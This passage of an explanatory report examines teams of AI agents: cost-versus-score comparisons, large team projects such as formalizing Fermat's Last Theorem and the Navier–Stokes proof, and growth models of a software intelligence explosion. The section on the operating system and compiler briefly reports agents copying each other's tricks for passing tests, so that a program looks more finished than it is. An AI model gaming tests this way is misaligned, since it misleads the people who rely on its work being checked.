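| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 minutes | 93.2%, $122, 174 minutes |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for that gain was 2.3 to 12.4 points, so the team was probably better, but it is unclear by how much. A single Sol agent at maximum effort did better than the medium-effort team, but it cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long.

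Opus gained nothing at medium effort. At maximum effort its team scored 3.4 points higher, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Vals AI ran each setup only once, so it can't rule out a useful improvement at five times the price. Opus's teams were also slower than its single agents. Their lead usually wrote down how the parts of the application would fit together before sending out builders and testers in waves, while Sol's lead divided up the work within the first few minutes.

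The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of team. One Opus agent at medium effort cost less than half as much as Sol's maximum-effort team and scored about the same. But the scores were so close to 100% that they reveal little about what a better model or a team could do on a harder project.

### A lone agent with time and a memory

These experiments don't include a single agent with a good memory and as much time as it can use. Wang and colleagues' separate agents come close to showing the effect of more time, since their combined results show what one agent could do in a hundred fresh attempts. But that agent would remember nothing between attempts, while members of a team could read about each other's failures.

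Anthropic's single agent on BrowseComp comes closer to matching a team's memory. It could use 10 million tokens and condense its notes whenever its context filled up, but it still scored four points below the orchestrator with helpers. That is some evidence that teams have greater reach, but condensing notes can lose details, and the orchestrator had no token limit. Giving a single agent more time may not be enough either, since the lone agents on the classification task gained so little in their last six hours. They may have been too committed to their first approach, a commitment that a second agent would not have shared.

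A better test would use the language-model layer, where separate agents got stuck. One agent would get 120 hours, the same total as a team of ten, and its own copy of the forum. It would start afresh every 12 hours but could read its notes from earlier attempts. If it reached 13 runs per millisecond, the team average, teamwork would have saved four and a half days without extending what the model could do. If it stayed below 12, working side by side would have improved the result beyond what one agent could achieve with the same total time and its own notes.

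The lone agent has a reasonable chance. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agents that reread their own answers improved about as much as agents that read their teammates' answers, and Żywot and colleagues found that keeping a good record of progress helped a single orchestrator a lot. But a lone agent that reads its own notes may keep returning to the approach that looked best at first, whereas ten agents starting together may try ten different things. The researchers could check for this by running the lone agent without its notes on some attempts.

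Matching a team of 100 this way would take 50 days, which may be partly why researchers rarely try it. The test against a team of ten takes five days and uses about as much compute as a single team.

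## Large projects carried out by teams of agents

Teams of agents have also carried out much larger projects, but the companies involved haven't reported repeating one with only the number of agents changed. Their accounts are like medical case reports, which describe a patient's recovery without a comparison group. They prove that a team can do something, but not that a tenth as many agents would have failed. Companies also choose which projects to announce. When Vals AI ran the same models alone and in teams, only one of its four comparisons showed a clear difference, so some successful projects may not have needed their teams.

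### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. To *formalize* a proof is to rewrite it in a proof-checking language such as Lean. Whoever does this already knows roughly how the argument goes, but also has to prove any theorems the original proof cites that aren't in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathematicians expected formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem to take years.

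Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. Anthropic announced the result in September 2026, and its *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to 7–17 August. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told them what to do next, for example to finish proving one of Mazur's theorems soon.

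Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of what they had proved and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated each other's work. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents can find unproved statements that are ready to work on. It also stores statements separately from their proofs, and describes each theorem in plain language so that agents can find and reuse it.

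This is some evidence that how a team is organised can determine whether it finishes at all. The comparison is imperfect, because the attempts happened one after another and about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed ones. Still, the result is consistent with the experiments in which agents failed to share what they knew. With Prove2Me, agents no longer had to remember the state of the project or ask each other about it.

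The result is much weaker evidence about whether agents can find new mathematics. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that other mathematicians had worked out.

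### Fermat's Last Theorem with 1,000 agents

In November, Anthropic announced that a team of 1,000 agents had formalized the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, calls the run a toy experiment. Anthropic told one lead agent to split up the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers, but left the method to the agents.

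The agents had 60 statements to prove, the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access and submitted finished proofs to a shared collection, which a grader checked with Lean. All the agents could read from and write to one database.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) that in the first ten minutes, the lead used these tools to set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. The tables were in effect a simple replacement for Prove2Me. The lead then assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement.

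After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements, and helpers had reported that 47 others were too hard for the time available. The lead set those 47 aside and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. When the agents returned to the hard statements, helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and picked up new ones without waiting for orders. This avoided much of the delay that Samway and colleagues saw when a lead and its helpers had to wait for each other.

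The hardest step was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, a result from around 1980 that Wiles's proof relies on. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. Once the team had proved almost everything else, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, breaking up any piece that was still too large. The team finished the step after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the whole proof 18 minutes later.

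Lean lets agents work on many parts of such a tree at once. An agent can use an unproved statement by putting a placeholder where the proof should go, as long as somebody supplies the proof before the end. So one helper can show that three smaller results imply a larger one while others are still proving the three. If every proof had to wait for the ones below it, 750 helpers would have spent far more of their time idle.

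The team of dozens must also have proved Langlands–Tunnell in August, or found a way around it, because their proof of Fermat's theorem has no gaps. So the agent's estimate of 1% probably shows that agents are bad at predicting what a team can do once it has divided up a problem, not that only a very large team could have proved Langlands–Tunnell.

### What changed between the two runs

The 1,000-agent team was about nine times as fast, but its size was only one of several differences.

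| | Announced in September 2026 | Announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About a third as many |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh as long |
| Model | An internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | General-purpose tools and a shared database |
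| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Starting material beyond Mathlib | Some work from failed attempts | A list of 60 statements, the definitions they use, and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier run |

The larger team's run took a ninth as long as the smaller team's. The larger team needed a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast, at 70 million an hour compared with 23 million.

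More agents could easily explain the faster pace, but they probably don't explain the smaller number of tokens, because larger teams usually use more tokens on messages and duplicated work. The better model and the starting material probably account for most of that saving. The 47 lemmas are few next to 29,500 theorems, but the proof of a single deep lemma can depend on hundreds of others. The definitions also mattered, since the team of dozens had to work out its own. The earlier proof was also on GitHub by November, so a fair comparison would require confirming that the newer model hadn't seen it in training.

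Even the pace rose by much less than the number of agents. If "dozens" means about 50, 20 times as many agents wrote only three times as many tokens per hour, so each wrote about 15% as much. Many were probably waiting for Lean to check a proof, or for a task they could usefully start. A safety system also had to check every command and file edit before it took effect.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

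The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, meaning that the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that agents running an unreleased model proved for the first time that this can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

The company began on 1 September, after rumours that somebody else had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and on some easier ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, it asked some groups to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

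One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a newer version of the model partway through, and used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

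The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 48,000 per message. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each sent a message about every 20 minutes on average. So they were in regular contact but spent most of their tokens on their own work.

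OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

### How much credit the team deserves

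OpenAI's Noam Brown said of this result, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," according to Understanding AI, and added that OpenAI had trained a very powerful model. Brown also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI hasn't tested this because running thousands of agents costs so much.

Brown has little reason to play down the multi-agent work, which makes this assessment more credible, although OpenAI also benefits if people think its new model is very strong. The 10% is hard to interpret. Suppose the previous model would have failed with any number of agents, and one agent running the new model would have needed several decades. Then OpenAI needed both the new model and the team to have a proof by September, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. Brown may mean that a lone agent would have found the proof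 eventually, in which case the team only sped up the work.

If the proof needed all 130 billion tokens and each agent kept up the same pace, a team of 1,000 would have taken 880 hours, or about five weeks. It could have finished nearly as soon as the full team of 10,000 only if most of the work by the other 9,000 agents was redundant. That is quite possible, since even ten agents duplicate some effort, but the total number of tokens doesn't show how many were necessary.

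Smaller efforts on related problems also made substantial progress. The hundred agents on the Euler problem used at most 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. They used AI. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster wrote that a mathematician and a language model could now do all this work in a month. Buckmaster says OpenAI's proof took the same broad approach as theirs, one that almost nobody else was pursuing.

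These results suggest that a strong model with a good approach can do a lot without thousands of agents. Neither smaller effort solved Navier–Stokes, however, so the results don't show that a hundred agents could have solved it. The large team may have been most useful for trying many approaches before anyone knew which would work. The later agents also benefited from the Euler solution.

Knowing more about the runs that failed would help researchers see whether large groups of agents usually got further than small ones. In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that anyone who uses agents to get a mathematical result should document their methods, as experimental scientists do. Woit is mainly concerned with who deserves credit and whether others can use the methods, but a record of prompts, group sizes and dead ends would also let researchers make this comparison.

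### An operating system and a compiler

Agent teams have also built large pieces of software. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, file storage, a windowed interface, a login screen and an installer.

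Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an earlier project in which a much smaller team of 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. Their compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The two projects are too different to compare directly, but Carlini's is strong evidence that building a complex system doesn't take a thousand agents.

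Software tests are also weaker evidence than a Lean proof. A tester can easily see whether an operating system starts up and saves a file, but it is much harder to tell whether an attacker can get past the login screen, or whether files survive if the power fails at a bad moment. The prototype shows that a large team can make many parts work together, but not how reliable those parts are. Agents that copy each other's tricks for passing a test, as Vaid's did, could also make a program look more finished than it is.

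### What made the work suitable for teams

In all of these projects, a computer could check at least some of the work, and the agents could divide the work into parts with clear boundaries. The two conditions support each other. A helper in the Fermat project could use another helper's theorem after reading only its statement, because Lean had checked the proof or would check it before the project ended. A programmer can also use a disk driver without knowing how it works if the tests are good.

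A large tree of subtasks is fragile without reliable checking. If each of the 2,418 pieces of the Langlands–Tunnell proof had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an undetected error, the chance that every piece was correct would be only about 9%. One error in a proof can undermine everything that depends on it, so the team would have needed either far more careful agents or some way to recheck the results.

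The Navier–Stokes project met these conditions less fully. The agents could run code to test ideas, but since the Lean formalization came afterwards, they probably had to judge many incomplete arguments themselves. That makes the project the best evidence here that a large team can make progress without a computer checking every step. Even so, mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step is valid, and Lean could check the final answer.

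Much valuable work is hard to divide into independent parts and hard to test. A team studying why housing in a city has become so expensive could assign one agent to planning rules, another to interest rates and a third to migration, but each cause may change the effect of the others. The agent that combined the reports would need to know how the others reached their conclusions, and no test would show whether it had weighed them correctly. A thousand agents might produce a better study than one, or just a longer report in which the mistakes are harder to find. The projects described above provide little evidence about which is more likely.

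### What a controlled repeat would need

The most useful experiment would run the same model on the same task with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Each team size would need several runs, because a single result could be luck. Every team would also need the same tools, the same starting material and comparable hardware. Anthropic has already tried teams of 100, but Martin reports that more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the agents shared one machine and it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Comparing those runs with runs of 1,000 agents on separate machines would make the smaller teams look worse than they are.

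Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a public price of $40 per million output tokens, so the roughly 2 billion output tokens in the 1,000-agent run would cost about $80,000, excluding input tokens. But 1,000 agents working for 28.7 hours is 28,700 agent-hours. At the same average pace, a team of 100 would take 12 days, a team of ten four months and a lone agent more than three years. Smaller teams might waste less time waiting, but a lone agent would still need a very long time.

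A laboratory could therefore compare 100 agents with 1,000 on Fermat's theorem and test all four team sizes on a smaller project, such as Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic reports that agents running on three personal subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days.

If the team of 100 took about 12 days on Fermat's theorem, the other 900 agents would have made the work faster with almost no waste. If it finished in three days, most of them would have been redundant. If it repeatedly got stuck on Langlands–Tunnell, even with much more time, that would be evidence that the larger team could prove results the smaller one couldn't. Running 1,000 agents with the older model, and again without the 47 lemmas, would show how much of the improvement between August and November came from the newer model and how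 much from the lemmas.

To study work without a verifier, the laboratory could have teams of the same four sizes write research papers and send the papers to expert reviewers who don't know how many agents wrote each one. Reviewers' judgments of the same paper vary far more than Lean's results on the same proof, so this would take many papers.

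## Models of takeoff: the number, speed and quality of AI researchers

If agents speed up AI research, better agents arrive sooner and speed it up further. A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating AI progress driven by this loop alone, with a fixed stock of hardware. Models of the loop mostly treat AI researchers as a growing workforce. They differ in whether the researchers also become faster or better, and in which other inputs they treat as necessary for research.

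### The growth equation

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be the number of researchers. The usual model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−d)

Here c is a constant, and λ is the parallelization exponent, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The exponent d describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of S divides the pace by 2^d if the number of researchers stays the same.

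Once AI can do all the research, better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − d). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than d, because each improvement adds more research than the next one needs, and slows if λ is smaller than d.

Suppose d is 0.6 and software currently doubles in efficiency every six months, roughly the pace Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With λ = 1, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 23 months, compared with 60 at a steady pace. With λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, and ten take 84 months.

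In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 25 months. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Such an equation may describe part of the path well and then stop applying as software approaches some limit.

Comparing λ with d shows only whether progress keeps accelerating, but there could also be a single large jump when AI researchers first take over from people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's hardware can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens for a day of research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models, and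 it leaves none for customers.

A company with 2,000 human researchers would then have 10,000 times as many researchers. Even with λ = 0.5, progress would be 100 times as fast, and software would double in less than two days. The 7% slowdown per doubling would hardly matter, since ten doublings would take only 25 days. No laboratory could train and test ten generations of models that quickly, so the equation must leave out something important.

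### Estimates of λ

In Eth and Davidson's illustration, output doubles when the number of researchers doubles, so λ is 1. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40. Tests of agent teams give lower values. The speedups in Anthropic's experiments imply 0.54 for three agents writing programs and 0.68 for five searching the web. The table shows what each value of λ would imply if it stayed constant as the workforce grew.

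| Basis | λ | Pace with twice as many researchers | Pace with 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 2.6 times | about 400,000 times |
| Eth and Davidson's illustration | 1 | 2 times | 10,000 times |
| Five agents searching the web | 0.68 | 1.6 times | about 540 times |
| Three agents writing programs | 0.54 | 1.4 times | about 140 times |

The last column extrapolates far beyond the data. The programming result fits λ = 0.54 and the threefold limit from Amdahl's law equally well, so 10,000 agents might be worth 140 or only three. Searching the web and writing a program to match an existing one may also be poor guides to research.

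Chan and colleagues' value of 1.4 is also surprising, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A value of 1.4 would mean that adding a second team makes the first more productive. That might happen in a young field where people share tools, but it is hard to believe it would continue up to 20 million researchers.

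The likely explanation is what the labour term includes. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates for three areas of AI research from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measured labour by counting the people who published papers. The equation has no separate term for compute or data. Laboratories were buying far more computing power over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Author counts can also be too high or too low, because people in neighbouring fields contribute ideas too.

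But a lower λ wouldn't by itself rule out an explosion, because d is estimated from the same historical data. If software and the research workforce have each grown at a steady rate, λ/d equals the growth rate of software divided by that of the workforce, so the data determine this ratio much better than either exponent. Chan and colleagues' values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for d, a ratio of about 1.4. If λ had really been 0.7 for human researchers, d would have been about 0.5, and the loop would still accelerate.

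The loop could fail if AI researchers are worse at working in parallel than the people who produced that history. With d at 1.01, progress would slow if a team of agents had a λ of 0.7. But agents may work together better than people do. Nobody seems to have measured λ for people and agents on the same research problem, so it is risky to put a value from agent experiments into an equation fitted to human research.

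The ratio is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of them extend well below 1, one as low as 0.38. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed near its central value and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

### Why λ can't stay constant

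*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that at any moment there is a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use. For example, a robot factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers it hires today, because they have to find an improvement, make it and test it, probably several times over. A model with a constant λ has no such ceiling, so it must eventually give the wrong answer.

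Trammell calls whatever raises the ceiling *parallelization technology*. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's tools for agent teams are another example, and so is Prove2Me, the platform from the first Fermat project.

The loop's behavior depends on how quickly this technology improves. Suppose the ceiling limits research and rises as S^p. With λ = 1, the growth rate is proportional to S^(p − d). If d is 0.6 and p is 0.8, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. If p is 0.6, progress is exponential, and if p is lower, the growth rate falls over time. If p is 1 or more, the ceiling keeps up with the workforce and the original result holds.

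Trammell expects a large jump in the ceiling when AI researchers replace people, because new agents can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results. But today's agents also have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

To measure the ceiling, a laboratory could give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the ceiling changes. Trammell fixes the period because, over a longer one, it would be hard to tell whether slower progress came from agents getting in each other's way or from the easy ideas running out.

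### Naam's objection

Naam thinks even the modest values of λ are too high. Naam interprets experiments with larger teams as showing that results rise with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly.

Logarithmic returns would stop the loop from accelerating for any positive d. If R grows from 10,000 to 100 million, its logarithm only doubles, while software improves 10,000-fold. With d at 0.6, each further improvement is then about 250 times as hard. Even with d at 0.1, it is 2.5 times as hard, which outweighs the doubling.

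However, most of the experiments behind these curves measure scores on a fixed set of problems rather than research output. A score near its maximum has little room to rise. A laboratory also has many different problems to work on, and Naam accepts that independent jobs can have linear returns.

Naam replies that tuning many details in parallel isn't enough, and that a runaway loop would probably need conceptual breakthroughs. This argument has some merit. Even Eth and Davidson think that the biggest advances in the use of language models have looked more like new capabilities than savings in compute. One example is training on human feedback, which turned programs that imitate internet text into assistants. A thousand agents each trying small changes to existing training methods might never have thought of it. But small changes can also add up to a lot, and it is unclear how much progress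 comes from each kind of discovery.

Naam also points to OpenAI, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens were labour and experiments were research output, this would imply a λ of about 0.1.

Neither substitution works very well. A researcher who starts asking an agent to explain code uses more tokens without running any more experiments. The starting point was probably also very low. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI warned that such figures don't measure research progress.

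Experiments also need computing power. If computing power per researcher rose by only 60%, each researcher could run at most 1.6 times as many experiments of the same size, however good their agents were. Researchers could choose better experiments, but counting experiments wouldn't measure that improvement. The OpenAI figure therefore seems to be better evidence that computing power limits research than that agents work badly together.

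Naam's earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, combined several kinds of data and estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam calls the calibration tentative and expects to revise it as systems improve.

### Better researchers as well as more of them

The growth equation includes the number of researchers but not how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false, more copies of a weak model can't always replace a better one.

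Tadepalli therefore separates *efficiency*, which determines how much AI labour the hardware supplies, from *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of work on some holds back the rest. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how well tasks can replace one another, unlimited AI labour that could do only half the tasks would raise research output by a factor of at most 5.9, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be a factor of about 370.

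Capability isn't enough either if the hardware can't run many AI researchers. Suppose AI can do 99% of the tasks, but the hardware can run only as many AI researchers as there are human ones. The combined workforce then doubles, so output can at most double.

Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for the loop to accelerate. Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with wide intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Most of the uncertainty that better data could remove is about efficiency. An explosion never occurred in the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest 20%.

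The model leaves out the compute that experiments and training require, so the 49% isn't an overall probability. It also gives quality a limited role. In the model, an AI either can or can't do a task, and a brilliant answer counts the same as a larger amount of ordinary work, which omits part of what makes Radford hard to replace.

Some forecasts assume that AIs will be highly intelligent as well as numerous. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI might soon resemble "a 'country of geniuses in a datacenter'". Naam agrees that the intelligence of each mind is crucial to this picture. An objection to running millions of copies of today's models therefore doesn't show that millions of much better ones would achieve little. By contrast, Ord objects that the standard equation leaves out gains in quality and shows only a "labour explosion",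 because the software gets cheaper to run but no smarter.

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes a term for *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results. A simple way to add taste to the growth equation is to multiply the pace by q, the value of an average experiment. If q grows as S^0.2, with λ = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the exponent on S becomes 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.1, and progress accelerates instead of slowing. Duplicated work reduces the gains from adding researchers, but not the gains from better taste.

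The returns to better taste could fall past some threshold, though. If one experiment in a hundred leads to an improvement, a researcher who picked only the successful ones would progress 100 times as fast as one who chose at random. To progress any faster, the researcher would have to think of experiments with larger payoffs.

The speed of AI researchers is a separate factor from their number and quality, and a 2025 thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland varies all three. They imagine an AI company with fewer, slower and less able researchers than a real company, but the same total computing power for experiments. It would presumably make much slower progress. They suggest that a real company might look just as slow beside an automated one that has 50 times as many researchers, who think 50 times as fast and are also better at their jobs.

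With λ = 0.5, having 50 times as many researchers makes progress about seven times as fast. Having researchers who think 50 times as fast could in principle make progress 50 times as fast, because one fast researcher doesn't have to coordinate with 49 others and can take each step sooner. But they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Better software can increase the number, speed and quality of AI researchers in any combination. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Greenblatt estimates that a million-fold increase in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies that think four times as fast and are significantly more capable. The copies and their speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for capability.

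When λ is low, a laboratory has good reason to choose such a mixture. If λ is 0.5, putting the whole million-fold gain into copies makes progress 1,000 times as fast. Greenblatt's mixture makes it about 126 times as fast before counting the extra capability, so the mixture is faster overall if better researchers achieve at least eight times as much. If λ is 1, they would have to achieve 250 times as much. Naam's evidence that adding researchers helps little may therefore be a reason to expect laboratories to put more of their gains into quality.

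### How speed turns into capability

On a fixed task, a team of agents may only reach the same result sooner. AI research is different because the result can be a more capable model.

Suppose 1,000 agents each spend a day finding a change that makes training 0.1% more efficient. If the changes are all different and can be combined, training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. A single agent would have needed nearly three years to find them all. The laboratory can therefore train a better model on the same chips years sooner than it could have with one agent, and that model may solve problems that none of the 1,000 agents could.

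Duplicated work would make the gain much smaller. If the agents find only 100 different changes between them, training becomes about 10% more efficient. Some changes may also cancel each other out or work only on small models.

Forethought says a company can use such a gain to make a model as good as the last one for less money, or a better model for the same money. Most companies do both. Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence is therefore useful for judging what a team of today's models can do, but less useful for forecasting what the team might lead to.

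Part of this loop already exists. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto reports that OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour and skills. But Luna is cheaper than Sol, and an agent that can train a weaker model may not be able to train one better than itself.

The conversion also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can last three months or more. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*, and shows that progress can't become infinite by any fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. Even if it stays constant, growth can be extremely fast. If each generation took three months and was ten times as good as the last, AI would improve 10,000-fold in a year.

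Forethought suggests that more efficient training could shorten each run. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train an equally good model in half the time, or a better one in the same time. To speed up both training and model improvement, it needs larger gains in efficiency with each generation. Laboratories can partly avoid waiting for new training runs by repeatedly post-training one model instead of starting again, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

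### The compute that experiments need

A better idea for training a model is worth little until somebody tests it, and tests use the same kind of chips that AI researchers run on. Economists often describe a pair of inputs like this with the formula

research output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The two halves give them equal weight. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfectly interchangeable. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits the result.

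With ρ at −0.2 and compute fixed, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.4. Increasing labour 10,000-fold multiplies it by only 15, and infinite labour multiplies it by 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* puts the limit at about 30 times for the same ρ, with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

This formula also shows why Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison might not hold equally well in both directions. With the same ρ, a company with a fiftieth of today's research labour would progress about a tenth as fast, but one with 50 times today's labour would progress only about five times as fast. People are probably right that the slow corporation would be very slow, but that doesn't guarantee an equally large gain from automation.

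A limit of 30 would prevent a runaway explosion, but progress would still be fast, with a year's worth taking about 12 days. The limit could be higher if better researchers learn more from each experiment, because the formula counts skill only as extra labour.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate how easily labour and compute replace each other by fitting two versions of a formula like this one to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues read the limited evidence as suggesting that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow.

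Suppose an experiment must use a hundredth as much compute as the best current model for its results to be reliable. A software improvement then doubles the useful training work each chip can do. If the laboratory uses this gain to train a model that is effectively twice as large, each experiment must also double in size, so the laboratory can run no more experiments than before. If experiments could stay the same size, it could run twice as many.

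Both seem plausible. Researchers have extrapolated successfully from very small models, but some ideas work only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small ones with little. Better theory might let AI researchers predict such differences. Their intelligence would then partly make up for the missing chips. Data from four companies over ten years probably aren't enough to show how often that will be possible.

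In Ho and Whitfill's figures, the return to software research depends heavily on whether compute can grow. In one calculation, software grew at a rate of about 1.1, research compute at 1.3 and the number of researchers at 0.85. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, total input grew at about 1.15, so the return (software growth divided by input growth) was slightly below 1. With compute fixed, only the labour third can grow, which cuts the return to about 0.32, far below the 1 needed for acceleration.

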